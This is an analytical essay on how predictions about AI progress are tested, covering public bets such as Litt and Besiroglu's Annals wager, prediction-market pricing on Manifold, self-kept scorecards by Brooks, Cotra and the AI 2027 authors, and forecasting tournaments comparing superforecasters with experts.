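At these stakes, Besiroglu breaks even on average if his prediction has a 25 percent chance of coming true. In an Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt treated 25 percent as roughly his own estimate and thought it might be a little low. At exactly 25 percent, his expected profit from the bet would be zero. Litt was the skeptic in this dispute, but he had never thought Besiroglu's prediction was absurd.

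By February 2026, Litt had changed his mind. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes him as writing "I now expect to lose this bet". He thought he had misjudged even the models that already existed, and that this showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content.

On 1 August OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. None had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison noted in a blog post (Willison (2026)) that each solution had cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Failures matter to the bet because the $100,000 probably has to cover the average cost of getting a paper, including failed attempts, according to a reply to a trader who asked. At $2,000 per attempt, AI could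 fail 49 times for every success and still stay within the budget.

Litt conceded within days, more than three years early. He told Be Giant that AI still hadn't met the criterion, but that he expected it to very soon. So the bet ended because Litt expected to lose, and nobody had tested whether AI could write such papers repeatedly.

He also explained the error in his reasoning. He had imagined that an AI that could produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, and he now considered this "definitely not true". The models were doing high-quality work in only a small part of mathematics.

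In 2025, AI models already knew more mathematics than any person, and a human with that much knowledge would almost certainly be doing very good research. The models weren't, so it was natural to assume they lacked some necessary abilities. Litt found that they acquired some of these abilities much more easily than he had expected, and that they didn't need others because their superhuman strengths made up for the gaps.

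The assumption mattered because Litt and Besiroglu meant the bet as a proxy for whether AI would become better than top mathematicians at research in general. If a system that can write one *Annals* paper can write any of them, the result would come close to settling that question. Otherwise, Besiroglu could win while people are still better at most of mathematics.

Litt had already called the bet "a very poor proxy" in the Epoch AI interview. He said that some mathematicians produce *Annals* papers much faster than he does, but that he still has the advantage in some areas. He had also wondered, in the comments on Besiroglu's market, how to rule if AI could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. He hoped the situation would be clearer than that.

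Litt himself set up a market on the broader question, Manifold's *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* (2025). It depends on whether he believes in July 2028 that public AI tools have the advantage in every area of mathematical research. At one point its 87 traders gave this a 30 percent chance, about half the usual probability in the market on the bet. This market's deadline is 20 months earlier, which must explain part of the difference.

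In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude (Zvi, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge guided the approach for part of the work, so the proof may not meet Litt's condition that the AI work autonomously. Still, it makes Litt's concession look well timed. Litt had given only about a 15 percent chance, in the Epoch AI interview, that existing attempts to prove the hypothesis would succeed within ten years.

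### Four other bets

**Caplan's exams.** In January 2023 ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100 on Caplan's labour economics midterm, a D. Caplan thought at least 95 percent of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and he bet Barnett $500 at even odds that AI would not master his exams by 30 January 2029. Under the terms in *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023), Barnett chooses an AI, which takes Caplan's six most recent midterms once each, and Caplan grades them as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI gets at least an A− on five of the six. He can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, if he suspects unfair grading. Barnett paid his $500 in advance.

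OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. It scored 73 on the same midterm, an A, and Caplan admitted in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that "Base rates have clearly failed me". Barnett graded a separate attempt and gave it 66, also an A. In case GPT-4 had seen the old answers in training, Caplan then tried it on the first exam for a new course. It got the highest score in the class, and he called GPT-4 "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

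Although his opinion had changed within three months, he still didn't concede the bet, because he thought he had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck and inflation was reducing the real value of the eventual payment. The bet did make his mistake hard to forget. The Guardian published an interview with him, *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), almost six years before the deadline.

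**Seven milestones.** Barnett and Besiroglu had been on the skeptical side in 2022. They offered even odds that no more than one of seven things would happen before 2026. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists them:

- AI scores above 80 percent on every task in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.
- AI scores above 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
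- AI solves more than 80 percent of the competition-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS with its first answer.
- AI wins a gold medal in the IMO Grand Challenge, a version of the mathematical olympiad for machines.
- A company trains one model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion.
- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away, almost as fast as a person.
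- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Several of these milestones looked remote in 2022, but the enthusiasts needed only two to win. If all seven were independent and equally likely, the bet would be fair when each had about a 23 percent chance of being met. That figure would be higher if the milestones tend to be met together. Even if the robot and car milestones were both missed, Barnett and Besiroglu's chances of winning would not improve much.

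Barnett conceded well before the deadline. He said his timelines had been "simply too long", but also that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. If he had extrapolated existing trends, he would have seen that he was likely to lose unless progress slowed a lot. So the loss counts against his general view of AI, but it is also partly a result of the terms he chose.

**An AI market crash.** Remmelt bet $5,000 against $25,000 from the forum user Marcus that the AI market would crash. Remmelt thought he had about a one in four chance of winning, while Marcus put it at about 4 percent. By their own estimates, Remmelt expected to gain $2,500 on average and Marcus expected to gain $3,800. A crash required meeting at least two of three revenue criteria, one each for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business.

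Revenues grew instead, and Remmelt lowered his estimate of the chance of a crash to one in eight. At those odds he expected to lose $1,250 on average, but he said he would stick to the commitment. Early in 2026 another forum user worked out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned more than the thresholds for the whole year, so the crash criteria could no longer be met. Marcus agreed and asked for his money.

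When Remmelt lowered his estimate, he still thought a crash was fairly likely. From the start, he had thought the most plausible kind was a collapse in investment, during which customers might keep paying for their subscriptions. The criteria didn't measure investment, so he could have been right about a collapse and still lost the bet.

**A Turing test by 2029.** In the oldest of these bets, made in 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000, and the money goes to a charity chosen by the winner. Three judges will each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer must fool at least two judges, and its median ranking for humanness must equal or exceed those of two of the three people. These interviews are much longer than the conversations in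 most Turing tests, so success in a short chat doesn't settle the bet.

### How a market price forms

Manifold has two markets on Kapor and Kurzweil's test, and a list of related questions on the site once showed one at 59 percent and the other at 55. Both markets are about the same event, so at least one price must have been wrong.

Manifold's traders can buy YES shares, which pay 1 if the event happens, or NO shares, which pay 1 if it doesn't. If YES shares cost 0.56, a trader who thinks the event has a 70 percent chance expects to gain 0.14 on each. Buying YES pushes the price up and buying NO pushes it down, until nobody is willing to risk more to move it. The resulting price is closer to an average of traders' opinions weighted by money than to one that counts every trader equally.

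Besiroglu's market on the *Annals* bet stood at 63 percent in October 2025, with 190 traders. It fell to 56 percent in December, with 197 traders, and had returned to 63 percent by April 2026, with 293.

Large standing offers helped keep the price where it was. One trader offered 10,000 mana, Manifold's play money, for YES shares at 53 percent. To push the price below that, other traders would first have had to use up the offer by betting about 8,900 mana on NO. Several skeptics on the page had bet 50 mana each, and using up the offer would have taken almost 180 bets of that size.

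So the price could stay above 50 percent even if most people who looked at the question thought the event unlikely. One commenter put the probability in single digits. Another wanted to bet NO but worried that an AI company might claim success while hiding how much humans had helped.

The April price seems surprising because Litt, the judge, had announced in February that he expected to lose. He hadn't given a number, so traders may have read "expect" as a little over 50 percent. He conceded about four months later.

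Prices are much less reliable in a thin market, one with few traders and little money. When no other trader is waiting to take the opposite side, Manifold sells shares from a pool and adjusts the price by a formula. In a simple version of the formula, a pool with equal numbers of YES and NO shares gives a price of 50 percent. A bet of 100 mana on YES then raises the price to 80 percent if the pool has 100 shares of each kind, but only to 51 percent if it has 5,000 of each. The market on Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones had 17 traders and a total of 754 mana, so its price of 8 percent could have mostly reflected one person's opinion.

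The argument that betting discourages bluster is weaker when the stakes are play money. Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, its play currency, so they can bet carelessly without losing their own money. Experts have little reason to spend time correcting a wrong price. Traders may also share a bias. For example, a skeptic on Besiroglu's market complained that Manifold users tend to believe the big AI companies' marketing. On a real-money market, a skeptic who was right about that could profit by betting against them.

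Prices can also stay wrong because a market takes years to resolve. With the Turing test markets at 59 and 55 percent, a trader could buy YES at 0.55 mana in the lower-priced market and NO at 0.41 in the other. The pair costs 0.96 and, if both markets follow the same rules, pays 1 whatever happens. But the profit is only about 4 percent, and the mana could be tied up until the end of 2029. A trader who expects a better return elsewhere will not make the trade.

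Markets on human extinction combine most of these problems. One Manifold market gave a 7 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. A trader who is certain that it won't can pay 0.93 for a NO share and receive 1 in 2030, which is a poor return for the wait. Traders who buy YES can't collect if they are right, because they will be dead. A second market on almost the same question stood at 12 percent, but its creator plans to annul it in 2027, so traders on either side can't profit from being right.

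## Public records and scorecards of predictions

Anyone can publish a dated prediction and score it later, or score someone else's, without finding an opponent for a bet or traders for a market. For the score to be very informative, the prediction needs wording that nobody changes afterwards, a date, a probability, and a rule for deciding what happened.

People who record their own predictions can supply all four because they write the text, but they also grade their own predictions, which is a weakness. People who grade others can be more detached, but they have to work with whatever the speaker said, which may be an interview remark with no probability or definitions. They also choose which remarks to grade, and that choice can affect the results more than the grading does.

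### Rodney Brooks's 32-year record

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, published dozens of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday, and he has not changed the original wording. He mostly predicted that something would not happen before a given year. He predicted that a few things would happen by a given year, and he marked some "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

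Brooks (2026) reviews his predictions for the eighth time in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and concludes that they held up well but that he was "a little too optimistic". Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. Some took offence when he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent.

Brooks counts the electric-car prediction as correct, and it is, but it would also be correct if electric cars didn't reach 30 percent until 2127. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date, so a skeptic can name a date that is decades too soon and still be correct. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars (no earlier than 2032) and a permanent colony there (no earlier than 2036) were wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark both as "not wrong". None of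 the predictions has a probability, so readers can't tell from the record how confident he was in any of them.

Predictions are hard to score when the event seems to have happened early. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major US city before 2032. Waymo's taxis look like a counterexample. Around the start of 2025, he added a category to his scorecard, "hemming and hawing", for events that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what companies had promised. Waymo's cars get help from customer agents, remote staff who can give a car commands, and gig workers who do jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

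This is a real difference, and Brooks documents it well. But he introduced the category seven years into the exercise, he decides what belongs in it, and it protects his own predictions.

In the mid-2026 post *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) scores seven predictions before their dates, including one that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He had meant truly driverless cars, but in this post he also counts Waymo's. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten by the end of 2026, so he expected to be right under either definition.

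Brooks has also made five new predictions for the decade to the end of 2035, and they will be harder to grade. One is that the dexterity of robots in use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands", and there is no measurement that determines what counts as pathetic.

A self-kept record also contains only the predictions its author chose to publish. In 2018 Brooks nearly predicted when Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, but he left that out because he knew nothing about the subject. That was sensible, but his scorecard therefore tests him only on subjects where he felt confident.

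### Ten tasks with probabilities

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher known for her forecasts, attaches probabilities to her predictions. In December 2024 she answered a survey about what AI would do by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 she scored her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were somewhat too high on almost every benchmark and far too low on revenue. She expected leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue to rise from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion.

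Cotra suspects that some of that error came from the survey's starting figure. A friend estimated that revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If she had applied the same growth to that baseline, she would have forecast about $24 billion, so the wrong starting figure may explain about half of her error. FrontierMath was the only benchmark she underestimated, and timing contributed, because the best score jumped from 2 to 24 percent about a week after she answered.

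For 2026 she wrote down five pairs of tasks. She gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance for each harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) has her verdicts as of 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Verdict | Harder task (20%) | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player | Not yet |
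| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Not yet, but on track | A ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet, but possible |
| Game design | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A much longer or better game | Not yet |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

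Cotra delegated much of the checking to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, which sometimes disagreed. Fable judged that an AI had probably organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone publishing it. Sol judged that this probably hadn't happened yet, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. Fable also counted the four-minute film as done at first, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

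A single ruling can change a forecaster's score considerably, as with Cotra's prediction about the mathematics paper. After AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, Cotra assumed that AI had beaten her prediction. People then pointed out that she had written "write a paper", and that AI might not be able to explain its results well enough. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she called the prediction beaten "in spirit". Counting the task as done would raise her Brier score on that question from 0.04 to 0.64, and her average over all ten questions by 0.06.

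Cotra estimates that the milestones are arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she predicted. She says that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. Her list may therefore exaggerate how fast AI is improving at work that is harder to specify.

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely the forecasters thought each event was. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48 percent hit rate is impressive if the forecasters gave each event a 30 percent chance, but poor if they gave each an 80 percent chance. The score also depends on how partial hits are counted. Of the ten forecasts from 2025, two were hits and five were partial hits, so the year's score is 20 percent if partial hits count as misses, or 45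 percent if each counts as half a hit.

### Grading what other people said

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) selects what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. On 4 September 2026 it listed 11, of which five were settled. It counted one hit, the olympiad gold medal, and four misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years;
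- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90 percent of code;
- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, claimed that software would read scans better than radiologists by 2021, and added that people should stop training radiologists. The ledger grades him on whether AI displaced radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, which shows that it would have been a mistake to stop training them. Hinton may well have been wrong about ability too, but headcount is a poor proxy for it, because hospitals might employ more radiologists even if software read scans better. Two AI models checked the ledger's verdict blind and agreed with it. This makes it less likely that the evidence was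 misread, but it doesn't show that displacement was the right test of his claim.

The ledger credits its only successful prediction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, but he never made that prediction. In his bet with Paul Christiano, he only put the chance at 16 percent or more.

Taylor reviewed predictions about 2025 from more people and was just as harsh. She rated one of 12 predictions correct, one partly correct, and ten false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, and the tenth, her own, underestimated it. She warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive.

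Only one of the 12 predictions came with a probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. Taylor marked this "False", the same verdict she gave to predictions without any stated doubt, even though someone who says 60 percent expects to be wrong four times in ten.

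Grading everything a person has written is one way to avoid picking only the loudest claims. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt (2026) extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and had Claude and ChatGPT score them. Marcus did well, especially on specific technical criticisms.

Readers on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion copied by the site Frontpage, objected that no human had checked the audit's verdicts and that it scored each claim separately. Dave Goldblatt, who ran the audit, conceded that it was circular to have language models judge claims about language models. With separate scoring, an author can do well by being right in most sentences, even if the conclusion is wrong. One reader thought Marcus was best known for predicting a crash, a prediction the audit rated as wrong. Another suggested linking claims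 into chains, so that a true claim would count for less when Marcus used it to support a false one.

### Overhyped or underestimated?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they overestimated progress only slightly. A reader who saw only the ledger would instead conclude that AI is overhyped.

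Both verdicts can be accurate because they are about different people. The ledger's four misses come from two company heads, a carmaker who also runs an AI company, and a famous scientist. Todd relies mainly on surveys and panels, in which hundreds of people answered the same questions whether or not they had anything exciting to say. A panelist who expects slow progress still has to enter a number. In public debate, the same person might say nothing or dismiss somebody else's forecast. Few scorecards list dismissals, but Todd mentions one from 2025, when Marcus called a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy". Schmidt turned out to be among the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics.

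A ledger that records only hits and misses doesn't show how far off a prediction was. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026. McLau had expected an OpenAI model to prove it first, but his deadline was less than a year too early. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers that Todd cites, the median date for such a result was about 2054, 28 years too late. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. McLau's prediction is marked "False", but no scorecard records the typical researcher's larger error.

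Amodei's claim about code also looks different on this scale. Todd suggests that anyone who read a company leader's "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done quite well. An investor or a government might be content with a forecaster whose errors are that regular. The State of AI Report found that its own misses also had more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. It graded that prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

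The dates explain part of the contradiction. All five of the ledger's settled claims were due by the end of 2025, when enthusiasm about some benchmarks did look excessive. Cotra's scores for that year suggest the same, as do the results of a survey she took. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as a way to track the worldview behind *AI 2027*. Its respondents expected the best model to score 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but it scored 81 percent. Todd wrote ten months later, after a much faster year.

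Todd also had to choose his questions, and his verdict that "almost everyone underestimated AI" is based largely on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. On FrontierMath, he had forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026, and the best score had already reached 94 percent by September. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. His verdict is fair for test scores and sales, but someone who cares mainly about jobs could use the same evidence to say that forecasters were about right.

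Selecting claims by how they turned out is the worst method. The website Boys Who Cried AI, for example, seems to list only predictions that failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often such predictions fail. One of Taylor's readers proposed collecting every testable prediction by about 100 prominent commentators and grading them automatically. Choosing the commentators before looking at the results is the important part of this proposal. The collection would still leave out commentators who never make testable predictions.

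### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

The most detailed self-grading is of the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, measure how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. If the scenario has something happening six months after its start, and it takes eight, the pace is 75 percent. Unlike hit-or-miss grading, this measures how far off a date was. For instance, the scenario had the leading AI company reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

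In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo think computing power is less informative than abilities, so they averaged within each category first and got 58 to 66 percent.

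Lifland and Kokotajlo also had to decide which version of their prediction to grade for one measure, the length of coding tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Progress was 66 percent as fast as the graph they had published showed, but the graph contained an error. Progress was 104 percent as fast as a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario. They report both figures. The corrected trajectory is better evidence about the model, but readers in 2025 saw the published graph, and forecasters who record predictions in fixed wording should be judged on what they published.

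Graders can disagree about how accurate a forecast of a single test score was. The AI 2027 scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo used a best score of 74.5 percent and called progress "surprisingly slow", since AI had gained only 2.5 of the 13 points. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, compared the forecast with a score of 82 percent from late September and called it "remarkably close". The review used a score from after the forecast date and compared final scores rather than gains.

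In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate of how fast reality is moving from 65 percent of the scenario's speed to roughly 70 to 90 percent. They had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks and the late-2025 figures for computing power, so the increase isn't a clean measure of acceleration. They also list predictions that missed. The scenario had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They suspect that the survey was a bad choice, because AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier, but they left the miss in the record.

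*AI 2027* describes a scenario faster than its authors' median forecasts, so a pace below 100 percent doesn't mean that they overestimated AI. The scenario has an AI that could replace the best human programmers arriving in 2027, but Lifland's median was 2030. Todd, who cites the August estimate, considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period even though events have lagged behind it.

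### Only definite claims can fail

Lifland and Kokotajlo could calculate a pace only because the scenario had numbers and dates in it. If they had written only that AI would improve rapidly and alarm people, nobody could have found the error in their graph. Scorecards therefore put people who make specific predictions at a disadvantage, because only their predictions can be marked wrong. Amodei is included because he named a percentage and a period, while an executive who promises to "transform" programming never will be.

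Companies can be vague about the present too. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims that 12 AI developers made about their models. Only 21 percent were directly verifiable from the information the developers released with them.

Marcus has made both testable and vague predictions. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered to bet on five tasks that were definite enough for other people to turn into prediction markets. Forecasters now expect him to be wrong about at least the mathematical proofs, although none of the five can formally fail before 2029. Some of his forecasts for 2026 are much safer. For example, he wrote that 2025 "will be known as the year of the peak bubble", without saying by when or to whom. He also gave himself 16 out of 17 for his "high confidence" predictions about 2025. A commenter in a discussion copied by Frontpage accused him of combining obvious criticisms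 of AI with grand warnings that nobody could falsify. That accusation fits the bubble prediction well but is unfair to the 2022 list.

If Marcus's precise predictions fail, he still deserves credit for giving both sides something to test, which most participants in the debate never do. But he shouldn't get credit for accuracy, because forgiving precise mistakes would make the record useless for deciding whom to believe. A scorecard could show the two separately by listing how many testable predictions each person made and how they turned out. Readers could then see when someone had a perfect record because they had predicted almost nothing.

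Scoring can also remove the advantage of declining to answer. Anyone who doesn't give a probability can be assigned the score of a default forecast, such as the average of those who did. Under the Brier score, a person who believes the probability is p, when the default is c, expects to beat the default by (p − c)² by answering honestly. If the average is 80 percent and a skeptic believes 20 percent, the skeptic expects to do better by 0.36, a large margin. Someone who agrees with the average expects the same score whether or not they answer.

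This works only if someone asks everyone the same questions, and no one can force a chief executive to answer. Graders can at least give definite verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an assessment of a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, so readers can later tell whether the grader was wrong.

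The remaining problem is who should judge loosely worded predictions. The creator of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a market on another of Marcus's lists, considered the options. Forecasters who grade themselves have made questionable rulings. Traders who voted on the outcome would have a stake in it, as on Polymarket, though on Manifold the stake is only play money. One of the predictions is that AI models "still make stupid errors", so an AI model would be an awkward judge. The creator settled on "general consensus of some sort" and promised not to bet.

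## Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, the organizers choose the questions before anyone makes a forecast, and everyone answers the same ones, so nobody has to decide afterwards whose interview remarks to grade.

### How a tournament works

The best-known forecasting tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 and was funded by IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence. Sarma and colleagues credit it with showing that systematically tracking accuracy can identify people and methods that do much better than a simple baseline. The most accurate entrants became known as superforecasters. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), they were about 1.5 percent of a group who had volunteered because forecasting interested them.

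Most tournaments since then have worked in roughly the same way:

1. The organizers write dozens or hundreds of questions, each with a resolution criterion and a deadline.
2. Entrants give a probability for each yes-or-no question. For a quantity, such as a test score, they give a range of values and say how likely each part of it is.
3. They can change their forecasts when news arrives, and the organizers keep the old ones.
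4. As each question resolves, a scoring rule turns every forecast into points.
5. The organizers also pool the forecasts, usually by taking the median, and score the result as if it came from one more entrant.
6. The best entrants win prizes.

The more forecasters disagree, the more pooling their forecasts improves on their average Brier score. Suppose three people put an event at 30, 60 and 90 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.22, but their average forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16. The difference, 0.06, is the variance of the three forecasts, and this is true of any set of forecasts. Pooling doesn't correct a mistake that all the forecasters make.

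Prize rules affect how entrants behave. Metaculus ranks entrants in its tournaments for AI forecasters by total points, so that nobody can win by getting lucky on a few questions. In spring 2026, a bot whose average score would have put it in the top five came 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions.

A single bet does little to separate luck from skill. Suppose one forecaster has a 60 percent chance of beating another on any given question. The better forecaster will be ahead 60 percent of the time after one question, about 85 percent after 25 independent questions, and about 98 percent after 99. Questions about AI are rarely independent, so a tournament on AI needs more of them. A tournament also records each person's probability, while a bet shows only whether that probability is above or below the break-even point.

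Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. That leaves time for something to happen, and forecasters still get results soon enough to learn from their mistakes.

### Two early contests on AI progress

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The first results came due in 2022:

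| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognizing pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. When they made their forecasts, the best score on MATH was 6.9 percent, and they did not expect it to reach about 52 percent until 2025. Their error looked worse because the new record on MATH came out on the day of the deadline.

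The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, who used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50 percent in 2026.

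In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) graded the second-round forecasts, including his own. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6 percent, slightly below the middle of his range. The MMLU record, set by GPT-4, was somewhat above the middle of his range but far outside Hypermind's. Steinhardt thought the Metaculus community had done slightly better than he had. He ranked himself next, followed by AI experts and then superforecasters from another tournament, with Hypermind last.

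This ranking is rough. It covers only two benchmarks, and Steinhardt had to compare the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 with a newer Metaculus forecast because 2024 hadn't arrived yet.

Sarma and colleagues say machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year. But Steinhardt's poor opinion of the experts in the first year came from hallway conversations, whereas in the second year he had their formal forecasts, made with a little money at stake. He thinks the extra effort explains some of the difference, and that experts who choose to enter forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't.

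In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. Its 111 questions covered more than test scores and had deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, using the community's pooled forecast when each question closed.

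Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers that would appear. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that could have been chance. The errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so there was no sign of bias across all the questions together. The crowd's apparent neutrality between skeptics and enthusiasts therefore depended on the mix of questions.

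The forecasts weren't very accurate either. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, where higher is better and a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The average score in this tournament was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's questions about quantities. Prieto suggests that the AI questions were harder or that they attracted less careful forecasting, despite the prizes. Forecasts that were too high were often too high by a large margin.

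Prieto gave reasons to doubt the conclusion that AI does well on tests but has little effect on the rest of the world. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mainly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines lacked the graphics chips that AI uses. The number of new papers over six months may depend mostly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions had also resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

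### Superforecasters against experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct comparison between skilled general forecasters and subject experts. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated and forecast again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability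 forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side changed the other's views much.

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 questions. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened, and the superforecasters' were lower:

| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
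| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' probability was between two and four times as high on each line. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which by Bayes' rule would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI. But rapid improvement in language models led to all four, so the evidence is much closer in strength to one surprise than to four.

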